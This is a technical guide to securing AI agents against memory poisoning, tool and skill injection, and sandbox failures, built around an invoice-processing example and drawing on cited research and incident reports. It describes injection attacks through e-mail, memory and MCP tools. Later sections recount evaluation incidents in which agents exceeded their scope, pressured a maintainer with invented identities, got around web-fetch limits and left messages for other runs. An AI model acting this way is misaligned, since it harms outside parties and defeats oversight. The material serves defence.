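Xu and colleagues tested a memory that stores developers' rules separately from users' preferences, then added an instruction that the rules take priority. The table shows how often a malicious preference still made the agent choose the risky tool.

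| Framework | Model | One store | Two stores | Two stores and the priority instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | GPT-5 mini | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| LangChain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| LangChain | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex | GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

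Having two stores made little difference by itself in most cases, and the priority instruction worked well in only half of them. In most failures, the model had both texts in its context and still followed the preference. Because the results vary so much, a developer who changes the model or the framework has to test the instruction again.

Separation also does not filter out false facts, since a wrong account number belongs in the store for facts and would be handled there like a correct one.

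Giving each user a separate memory blocks the basic form of MINJA, though Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around this by taking over someone's account. It also stops the agent from applying what it learned from one user to another. The invoice company could separate its notes by supplier, so that an e-mail from one supplier can never create or change a note about another. This would limit the damage from a hacked mailbox to one supplier's payments, but general lessons, such as how to read a common invoice format, would need a separate store with stricter approval.

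### Expiry and deletion

An expiry date limits how long a false entry can do harm, but it does not stop an attack that succeeds before that date. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker can act immediately before the victim does. If the packaging supplier sends an invoice every week, a false note that expires after 90 days could misdirect about a dozen payments. A five-day limit would make the agent forget most useful things before the next invoice.

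Many memory systems mark outdated facts as invalid instead of deleting them, so that an auditor can see what the agent knew at an earlier date. Shen and colleagues tested whether five such systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) treat marked facts as invalid when queried. They loaded each system with a revoked policy, such as a rule that one person may transfer up to $1 million, and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question about the subject. They used nine scenarios and nine models.

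None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. Sometimes the system never recorded that the old policy was invalid. In other cases it recorded this but did not pass it to the application, or the mark was visible but the search did not use it. Two systems returned both policies, ranked the revoked one first in every scenario, and led the agents to take the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

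If the invoice company discovers a false account number and a clerk simply gives the agent the right one, the false number may stay in the store and rank above it. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks every entry passing from the store to the agent. It can withhold an outdated entry only if the system exposes the mark or if the returned entries plainly contradict each other. To verify a deletion, the company should therefore ask the memory service an ordinary question, such as "What is the packaging supplier's account number?", and check every entry it returns.

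### Returning to a clean memory

The company could save a copy of the memory every night and restore one from before the attack. Suppose a false note arrived on 3 March and the company found it on 24 March. Restoring the copy from 2 March would remove the note, but also everything the agent had learned since then from about 1,400 invoices. It would also bring back any errors that staff had corrected in those three weeks.

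Removing only the affected entries preserves more. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a test of seven recovery procedures on a store containing 30 malicious entries. Each procedure received the score

recovery = H(E, U) × R

where E is the share of the poison removed, U is the share of useful memory kept, and R measures how well the poison stays away afterwards. H is the harmonic mean, 2EU / (E + U), which is low if either share is low. Doing nothing scores zero, as does deleting everything. A procedure with 0.8 on all three measures would score 0.64.

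The best result was 0.64, for a procedure that removed every entry from an untrusted source. It dealt with four of the five kinds of malicious entry. In the fifth kind, a malicious instruction is part of an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source. No automatic procedure could remove this kind while keeping the useful memory. Deleting such an entry also deletes the true fact in it, so *memorywire* sets it aside for a person to review.

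### Tracing a false account number

On 3 March, an attacker e-mails from the packaging supplier's hacked mailbox, claiming that the supplier has changed banks. There is no invoice to pay, so the agent only saves a note: "Packaging supplier: new account ending 4471." When the session ends, the harness clears the agent's context. Two days later, the supplier warns its customers about the break-in, and the company deletes the e-mail.

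On 17 March, a genuine invoice for 11 pallets arrives with the correct account number. The agent retrieves the note, treats the number on the invoice as out of date and enters the false number from the note in the payment form. The payment tool's check against the supplier list stops this payment but leaves the note in memory, so the agent will make the same mistake with the next invoice.

To find the note and everything that came from it, the company needs five records.

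| Record | What it contains | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Read log | The entries retrieved in each session and the actions that followed | The note about account 4471 was in the model's input on 17 March |
| Write log | The time, session and full text of each entry | The agent wrote the note on 3 March |
| Origin | The message, sender and channel behind each entry | The note came from one e-mail, which the company has since deleted |
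| Derivation | The summaries, notes and procedures based on each entry | A session summary and a saved payment procedure contain the same number |
| Change history | Every edit and approval, with the person or program responsible | Nobody approved the note |

Memory products may not keep all of these. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records who created each entry, by what route, how much the system trusted the creator at the time, and every later change. An operator can use this to isolate everything one agent wrote. The invoice company has only one agent, so this search would return its entire memory. The company also needs a record of the original message's identity. The read log is just as important. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, lists among the things to trace whether an entry later influenced an important decision.

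The company should first stop the agent from writing or making payments, so that it doesn't copy the number again during the search. It can then look up every entry that came from the hacked mailbox since the break-in began, find the note, follow the derivation records to the summary and the procedure, and remove or correct all three. The read log lists the sessions that used any of them, and someone has to check each payment and outgoing e-mail from those sessions. Finally, the company should run the invoice of 17 March again in a test session and confirm that the payment form shows the right account. It should repeat the test after restoring any backup, since a copy made between 3 and 24 March would contain the note.

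## Tools and chains of tool calls

The false account number does damage only when the model puts it into a tool call and the harness runs that call, so a check before the call runs can stop it. But harm often comes from several calls, each of which the company would have permitted on its own.

### How a tool call works

When the invoice agent looks up a contract, the call goes through five stages:

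1. The harness puts a description of the search tool into the model's input. It gives the tool's name, its purpose in ordinary language and the arguments it takes, in this case a supplier number.
2. The model outputs a request in a set format that names the tool and fills in the number.
3. The harness reads the request and checks whether the agent may make this call with this argument.
4. If it may, the tool runs the search, using a password or access token that the model never needs to see.
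5. The harness adds the result to the conversation as text, and the model reads it before choosing its next step.

Until the fourth stage, the model has only produced text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) stresses that the application is responsible for executing or refusing a requested call. A format check will catch a supplier's name where a number belongs, but it won't catch an attacker's account number, which has the same format as a genuine one.

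The model reads a tool's description before calling it and the tool's result afterward. Whoever writes the description can influence the agent before it has called anything, as the MCPTox tests showed, and whoever writes the result can influence the agent's next step.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers used to connect each agent to each tool separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets any compatible agent discover the tools on a server, read their descriptions and call them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. With MCP, the invoice company could add a currency converter written by a stranger to its agent in a few minutes.

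The Model Context Protocol leaves most security decisions to the software at each end of a connection. Its specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself. It also says there "should" always be a human in the loop, but in standards "should" marks a recommendation, so a harness without any approval step can still comply.

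Servers can also attach annotations to their tools, such as a label marking a tool as read-only. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the specification requires clients to treat every annotation as an untrusted hint by default. The invoice company should therefore decide for itself which tools are read-only, because a malicious server could falsely label a tool that changes data.

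A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol gave developers more to check. The protocol no longer keeps sessions, according to its *Key Changes* (2026). A server that has to remember something between calls issues a handle, a short identifier that the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. If the model fills in that argument, hostile text might cause it to use a different handle, so the server has to verify that the handle belongs to the caller. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the overhaul as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

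### How permitted calls add up to a leak

Suppose a packaging firm that competes with the company's supplier sends an e-mail with a hidden request for the current pallet price. The agent reads the e-mail, searches the contracts and replies with the price. The company permits the agent to read mail, look up contracts and answer suppliers, so checking each call separately would find nothing wrong.

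In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named a combination that leaves an agent open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing the agent's tool for sending email may not be enough, because web requests, including requests to load an image, can also carry data out.

One tool can supply more than one of these properties. A mail reader gives an agent access to both private correspondence and strangers' messages, so adding a mail sender completes the trifecta. Willison also describes an attack on GitHub's official MCP server, which had all three properties by itself. The server could read public issues that an attacker had filed, open private code repositories and publish their contents in a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

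Willison considers even a filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks inadequate, and advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because most agents that handle a company's correspondence need all three properties. The trifecta also covers only data theft, and an attacker can get an agent to pay a false account without it revealing any secrets.

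### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to harmful actions. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any session. If it needs all three, a person or "another reliable means of validation" has to supervise it. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web (A) and knows the user's private details (B), so it asks for confirmation before booking. A coding agent that changes internal systems without much supervision (B and C) must only use material from trusted authors.

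The invoice agent's tools have these properties:

| Tool | A: untrustworthy input | B: sensitive access | C: change or communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contract search | Yes, if suppliers drafted the text | Yes | No |
| Warehouse query | No | Yes | No |
| Memory | Yes, if the agent saved it from an e-mail | Yes | Yes, when the agent writes |
| Payment form | No | Yes | Yes |
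| Mail sender | No | No | Yes |

The agent has all three properties, so it needs supervision. The clerk who releases payments provides some, but the agent still breaks the rule because nobody approves its e-mails or memory entries.

The company could fix this by splitting the work between two sessions. The first reads the e-mail and returns only a supplier number and an invoice number in a fixed format (A and B). The second starts fresh, takes the price, quantity and account number from records that staff maintain, and fills in the payment form (B and C). Memory can undo this separation even if each session follows the rule, so the reading session must not write notes that the payment session can read.

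The rule works badly for a job that runs overnight. Suppose the company wants its agent to settle disputed invoices while the office is closed. The agent has to read suppliers' explanations, check contracts and make payments, so it needs all three properties in one session, and nobody is there to approve anything. Meta concedes that background processes are hard to fit into the rule when human approval is "disruptive or ineffective".

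The company could hold the payments until morning, but if a clerk then approved 95 of them in five minutes, this would satisfy the rule without protecting much. The rule also puts a €40 payment to a listed account and a €40,000 payment to a new one under the same property, C. For the overnight job, a more useful rule would let the payment tool pay small sums to listed accounts and hold everything else. That might count as a reliable means of validation, but Meta doesn't define the term.

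### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent may have access to a company's bank account that a supplier lacks. If the supplier's e-mail gets the agent to make a payment, the agent has used its own authority for someone who has none. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list a version that involves several tools. For example, the output of a web search might lead an agent to misuse its access to a database.

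Letting an agent use a person's credentials makes the problem worse. If the agent logs in as the finance director, the bank cannot distinguish the agent's payments from the director's, and the company cannot block the agent's login without also blocking the director.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving the agent its own identity and connecting each task to the person or system that started it. Each task gets a token that records its purpose and limits. The harness exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for a particular resource and action, and keeps the credentials out of the model's input.

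For the pallet invoice, such a credential could permit one payment of up to €4,180 to the supplier's listed account within 15 minutes. An agent misled by a hostile e-mail could not use it to pay anyone else or to pay twice. This works only if the e-mail cannot influence the limits.

A task limit also helps when there is no attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract. The Rule of Two would not prevent this, and Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

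Narrow credentials do less to prevent leaks. The agent needs permission to e-mail the packaging supplier, and that same permission would let it send the supplier a competitor's prices.

### Brokers that check each call

A policy broker is software between the model and the tools that checks each requested call against written rules. In the Progent tests, such rules reduced successful attacks. Because every call depends on the broker, Dehghantanha lists brokers among the components that undermine the whole system if compromised.

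*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a broker that allows a tool call, denies it or asks a person. The broker applies absolute prohibitions first, then restrictions for the current run, the operator's rules and the defaults of the selected mode, such as read-only. When it denies a call, the harness tells the model not to attempt the same thing by other means. This is sensible because an agent that cannot use a payment form might otherwise look for another way to pay.

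In the published design, the broker allows a call if no rule matches it and the tool isn't marked as needing confirmation, so a call to an incorrectly registered tool could get through. In a customer support example, the broker sends a reply automatically if the reply's confidence score is at least 0.9. The model fills in that score as an argument, so hostile text could cause the model to enter 0.95. A broker's rules should rely on data that the model cannot write to, such as the supplier list.

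Jin and colleagues illustrate Agentao with three cases and state that they have not evaluated it quantitatively. Its code is public, but there are no measurements yet of how many attacks it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, presents a stricter design and some tests of it. An agent may acquire new tools and skills while it runs, but this never gives it more authority over existing resources. Each operation has to meet every condition in this rule:

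allowed = active process ∧ permission ∧ task limit ∧ (policy or human approval) ∧ budget ∧ recognised operation

The symbol ∧ means "and", so human approval cannot make up for a missing permission. If an attacker fooled the clerk into approving a payment to an account outside the agent's permissions, the system would still refuse it.

Agent libOS also handles crashes that occur during a call. If the harness fails after submitting a payment but before receiving confirmation, repeating the call could pay the supplier twice. The system records the outcome as unknown and does not repeat the call blindly.

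In 33 scripted tasks, none of the 119 effects that Agent libOS carried out was unauthorised, and it blocked none of the 119 permitted attempts. Of the 29 effects carried out by a simple wrapper that passed calls straight to the tools, 20 were unauthorised. Zhang built that wrapper without the relevant protections, so the comparison is weak evidence about rival products. Agent libOS also carried out no unauthorised effects without its approval check at the point of action, so these tests don't show that the check is necessary.

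Tests with a real model were much smaller. All 12 runs, three in each of four workflows, were safe and completed their tasks. An agent that failed in 20 per cent of runs would still produce 12 safe runs in a row about one time in 15. Another 80 scenarios were modelled without real tool calls. Zhang claims only that the system limits what an injected agent can do, not that it prevents prompt injection.

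### Labels that follow the data

A broker with access only to the current call may not detect that the price in an outgoing e-mail came from another supplier's contract. Labels that stay with the data, like CaMeL's, solve this. The general method is called information-flow control, and Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES on it.

FIDES uses two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and any combination that includes untrusted data is itself untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and a combination may be read only by those on every list. Suppose accounts, purchasing and the packaging supplier may read the supplier's contract, while accounts and the warehouse may read the delivery count. For a text that uses both, the permitted readers are

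{accounts, purchasing, supplier} ∩ {accounts, warehouse} = {accounts}

FIDES can then enforce two policies. The first prevents consequential calls, such as payments, from depending on untrusted data. The second allows data to be sent only to its permitted readers. It would stop the leak of pallet prices to a competitor, but it would also block the agent's legitimate e-mail about the twelfth pallet until someone made the supplier a permitted reader of its own delivery counts.

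If the model read a supplier's e-mail directly, the conversation would become untrusted and the agent could make no more payments in that session. FIDES avoids this by hiding the untrusted parts in variables, as in the dual-LLM pattern. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES keeps the step-by-step loop, so the agent can still react to trusted results. The agent can open a variable if necessary, but it then loses access to calls that require a trusted conversation.

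The design also lets a policy accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, because the answer carries only one bit and cannot contain an instruction. A false answer can still send execution down the wrong branch, as in CaMeL.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack and the number of successful injections in separate runs with attacks. The researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged from the injection count.

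| Agent | Policies | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that, with policies on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent, averaged over the four settings. For a company deciding whether to adopt such protection, the relevant comparison is with the unprotected agent, which completed 84 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 50 per cent for FIDES with policies. Some of this loss was intentional, since many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file. Some came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, completion of travel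 tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent, so today's models would probably lose less.

The zeros in the last column depend on correct labels. For this test, the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company cannot know in advance which fields attackers will use. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so its results do not cover poisoned descriptions from an MCP server.

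Scripts are harder to label than ordinary tool calls because their effects are difficult to predict. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) handles this by observing which files and network sources a command uses. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them against the policy, and it checks network requests before they are sent. It also stores labels with the files, so an untrusted document remains untrusted in later sessions.

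Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. On office-type tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. The drop in approvals matters to a clerk who would otherwise face hundreds of them. In separate runs without approvals, none of the 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the attackers fully controlled the model's output after the injection, though this attack set is small.

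### Third-party tools and skills

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Skills are both convenient and dangerous because the agent treats text written by a stranger as guidance on how to do its job.

In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) analyse these risks in OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers. They trace attacks across five kinds of trust boundary: the channels through which people reach the agent, its sessions and stored state, its tools, outside content and the supply of extensions. They treat malicious skills, poisoned memory and data theft as stages of one problem, in which untrusted influence gradually reaches more privileged parts of the system. The incidents they cite include a campaign that used OpenClaw skills to distribute Atomic, a program that steals data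 from Macs.

Suppose someone in accounts installs a public skill for checking VAT numbers, and its instructions direct the agent to email each invoice to an outside address for validation. The agent may comply and save the step as normal procedure, in which case the step would stay in memory even after the skill was removed. A broker could still block the emails because the address belongs to no supplier.

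Ma and colleagues recommend combining controls on extensions with isolation, narrowly scoped tools, memory protection and useful records. OpenAI adds that each tool or skill needs an owner and that a company should review updates, because a read-only connector may later be able to change data. Agent libOS automates part of this by storing a fingerprint of each registered MCP server and checking it again immediately before a call, so a changed registration invalidates the old permission.

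The invoice company should also test its tools in combination, as OpenAI advises. It could send the agent an e-mail asking for a harmless test price from another supplier's contract, then check whether that price appears in any outgoing message or web request. It should repeat the test whenever it adds a tool, because a new web reader, for example, could let the agent send data out in a way the mail rules don't cover.

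A broker has less information about what a skill does when the skill includes its own script. It receives a single request to run the script, which may then read files and contact servers without making another tool call. The environment in which the script runs determines what it can reach.

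## The execution sandbox and its limits

When the invoice agent writes a reconciliation script, nobody at the company reads the code before the harness runs it. If the model has read a hostile e-mail, the script may try to open unrelated files, start other programs or send data to a server. The sandbox's limits apply to the script and every program it starts, whatever the model wrote.

### What a sandbox restricts

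The reconciliation script has to read one folder, which holds the invoice figures, the contract price and the warehouse count, and write its result to another. The sandbox can hide every other file, including other suppliers' contracts. It can also hide the machine's other programs so that the script can't interfere with them. The script needs no passwords or network connection, so it should get neither. The sandbox can also cap the number of programs the script starts, its running time (for example, at 60 seconds) and its memory (for example, at 500 megabytes).

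A sandbox can also restrict system calls, which are the requests a program must send to the kernel to do things like open a file or a network connection. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware. Linux has more than 300 system calls, but a script that compares two numbers needs only a fraction of them. Blocking the others is useful because kernels contain programming errors, some of which can let a hostile program take over the whole machine if it reaches them.

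None of these limits affects whether the script's answer is right. The script could count 12 pallets instead of 11 without touching anything outside its folder. Its result is also passed out of the sandbox to the model by design, and the model can call the mail sender. If the script can read another supplier's contract, the price in that contract could reach an outsider by e-mail even though the sandbox has no network connection. The permission checks on tools have to cover this way of leaking data.

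### Four kinds of isolation

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the code inside them shares with the host machine running it, and hostile code can attack anything it shares.

| Method | What the code shares with the host | Cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system process limits, such as bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS | The kernel, and any host files the rules leave visible | Almost no delay, but the rules take care to write | An agent that works on a developer's own files |
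| Container | The kernel | Little delay; someone has to maintain the container's files | Code that the company has written or reviewed |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A small part of the kernel's functions | Slower file and network operations; some programs don't run | Large numbers of unreviewed scripts |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The hardware and the software that divides it up | Memory for a second kernel; a host that supports virtualisation | Code that may be hostile, or that comes from different customers |

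A container bundles a program with its own files and gives it a separate view of the machine's processes and network. It looks like a separate computer from the inside, so its isolation is easy to overestimate. All containers on a host share one kernel, so a serious flaw in that kernel can expose them all.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This second kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the real one, so an attacker normally has to defeat both. The detour slows down programs that open many files or connections but has little effect on arithmetic. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic runs code for its chat service, claude.ai, in short-lived gVisor containers that have no access to the user's own files.

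Firecracker, which Amazon released in 2018, runs code in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It simulates little hardware, so a machine can start in about 125 milliseconds and adds only about 5 megabytes of memory to what the code and its kernel use. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware among virtual machines. Hypervisors have flaws too, but they expose much less code to an attacker than a full kernel does.

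The invoice company could easily use the strongest of these, a fresh virtual machine for each invoice. At 125 milliseconds each, starting 2,000 of them would add about four minutes a month. The company also has good reason to use them, because the model writes its scripts after reading strangers' e-mails. Some rented servers don't support virtualisation, and gVisor would be a reasonable substitute on those.

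### Files, networks and credentials

The strongest isolation achieves little if the rules give the code too much access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, an October 2025 account of the sandbox in its programming agent Claude Code, explains why a sandbox needs to restrict both files and the network. A compromised agent with an open network can send out sensitive files, such as the keys programmers use to log in to servers. Closing the network is not enough if the agent can change any file, because it can then escape the sandbox and regain network access. At the invoice company, a script with write access to the whole machine could alter the harness, which runs outside the sandbox and is connected to the payment system.

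Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. All its internet traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program that refuses connections to unapproved domains and asks the user about new ones. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so code inside can't change the list of approved domains.

The rule for files is less clear. Anthropic writes in one place that the agent can only "access or modify" specific directories. In another, it writes that the sandbox blocks changes outside the working directory, but doesn't say whether it also blocks reading. An operator should test reading and writing separately, because a file the agent can read but not change may still contain a password.

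Both limits together still leave gaps. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that any permitted outbound connection can leak data the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage the project's code. It adds that a sandbox doesn't change what goes to the model's provider. If the invoice agent reads a contract to check a price, the contract's text goes to the provider however strictly the company has sandboxed the script runner.

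Credentials belong outside the sandbox because code that can read a password can usually copy it, and the copy still works after the sandbox is gone. When the web version of Claude Code saves work to GitHub, the sandbox holds only a substitute credential that a proxy outside the sandbox accepts. The proxy checks the request, including whether it targets the permitted branch, and attaches the real GitHub token only if the request passes. A hostile program could still damage that branch, but it couldn't take the token and use it elsewhere.

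The invoice agent's script needs neither the database password nor a proxy if the harness fetches the delivery count from the warehouse database and puts it in the script's folder.

### What the permission figures measure

Before Anthropic added the sandbox, Claude Code asked users for permission before most changes and commands. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced these requests by 84 per cent, because the agent could work freely inside the sandbox and had to ask only when it needed something outside it. Coverage in July 2026 reported that users had approved roughly 93 per cent of the requests. This is one reason to doubt that the requests protected users, who may have been approving them out of habit (approval fatigue).

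The reduction shows that a sandbox makes an agent much more convenient to use, but it is weak evidence of security, because a sandbox that permitted everything would reduce the requests by 100 per cent. The two figures imply that, of every 100 requests, users would have refused about seven and 16 would remain after sandboxing. They don't show whether those seven are among the 16 or, if some are not, whether the sandbox would have blocked them.

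The reasoning behind the design supports it better than the number does. Someone who answers 16 questions can consider each one more carefully than someone who answers 100, and the operating system enforces the boundary even when nobody is paying attention. How much this helps depends on where the operator sets the boundary.

### When the boundary breaks

Code can get past a boundary that the operator set up correctly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

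That disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that automated monitors searched recent internal runs and found no case of a model breaking the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. They did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none of these compromised outside systems. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation, and it has unreleased models look for ways out of its sandboxes so that it can close them.

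An ordinary company can't do that kind of research, but it can install security updates promptly and use a virtual machine instead of a plain container. It should also assume that a determined attacker may eventually get through, so the machine that runs the invoice agent's scripts should hold no bank login and no copy of the supplier list that anyone relies on.

### When the boundary holds but permits too much

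The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious incident in July 2026 even though no AI agent escaped its sandbox. The agents were doing a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, covers 122 runs with seven models. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out.

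AISI had given the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

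In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases the outcome depended narrowly on people being vigilant.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. A faster response would have required a program that compared each action with the scope of the exercise.

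Several other settings contributed. In some runs, the task description wrongly led the agent to believe it could succeed only by exceeding its brief, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it doesn't know how far the agents understood they were acting in the real world.

The rate of 10 in 122 does not predict how an invoice agent would behave, because a hacking exercise rewards persistence in getting round obstacles and these models ran without some of their usual safeguards. But a milder version of the problem could still occur. If the warehouse database is offline, the agent may look for a delivery count somewhere else, perhaps in the supplier's own e-mail. Anthropic now advises evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before they start. The company running the invoice agent could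 similarly let it hand an invoice to a clerk when a record is missing.

AISI had opened the network on purpose, but in four incidents involving Claude models, someone had left it open by mistake. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and disclosed on 30 July that in three of them a model had reached the internet and entered the live systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from the previous January, that the review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

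One partner had built the environments for all four evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had given the model access. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it reached were real. It now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if a setting is wrong. The new wording is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prevent the model from accessing the internet.

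Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. By the end of August it had added a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to using a sandbox that by default has no internet access and can reach only the model's API, keeping the API keys outside the sandbox, and verifying all this before every evaluation.

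Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes further cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got at data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, which suggests that such limits should apply to the final destination as well as the address the model writes. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

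Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It is also improving its monitoring, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer provides open internet access by default in its cyber tests and now requires a justification for granting it. AISI is building finer network controls into its exercises instead of closing the network entirely, to keep them realistic.

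A company that only wants its invoices checked doesn't face that trade-off. Its reconciliation script doesn't need the internet, so the sandbox can block network access without affecting the script.

### Checking the configuration

An assessor should test the sandbox's limits from inside it, because the written settings may not match what the sandbox permits. The invoice company can put these tests in a short script that runs whenever a sandbox starts. If any forbidden action succeeds, the script stops the job.

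To check outbound access, the script can try to contact a company-owned server by name and by IP address, and both attempts should fail. Name lookups need a separate test, since they can carry small amounts of data out even when the sandbox blocks ordinary connections. If the sandbox has a list of permitted sites, the assessor should check what an agent can do on each one. GitHub is a normal place to download software, but AISI's agents also used it to post messages and propose changes to other people's projects. Permitting a whole domain is therefore too broad for any site that accepts uploads, and a proxy that checks each request is safer.

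A sandbox that can't reach the internet directly can still reach it through a shared internal service, such as a server that downloads software packages from whatever address it receives. A list of websites won't show this route, so the assessor should list every internal service within reach and find out what each can do with its own permissions. In its own hardening work, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, retired shared internal services and required the remaining ones to verify one another's identity. On Linux, Anthropic also offers a filter for Claude Code that blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on one machine use to exchange data. The filter is optional, so an assessor has to check that it is installed.

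A simple way to test the sandbox is to run a script that tries to create a file in the user's home directory. If this succeeds and the rules don't allow it, the sandbox may not be running at all. The script should then try to read the contract store, the supplier list and the harness's code, to check whether they are mounted, meaning that the operator has made these host files visible inside the sandbox. The assessor also needs to know what happens to the files that the script is allowed to change. If the harness later runs one of them outside the sandbox, a hostile script can get its own code run there without having to break out of the sandbox.

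The company can check for exposed secrets without risking real ones. In a test copy of the system, it replaces each password and access token with a harmless, unique string, processes a few invoices, and searches the sandbox's files, settings and output for those strings. Any string it finds shows where a real password or token would have been exposed. On a rented cloud machine, the script should also confirm that it can't reach the internal address where such machines get their credentials.

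Channels between agents are the easiest to miss because they can run through places that nobody set up for communication. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with directions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used what it had left. The virtual machines separated the runs from AISI's other systems, but the runs were still connected to one another through the open internet.

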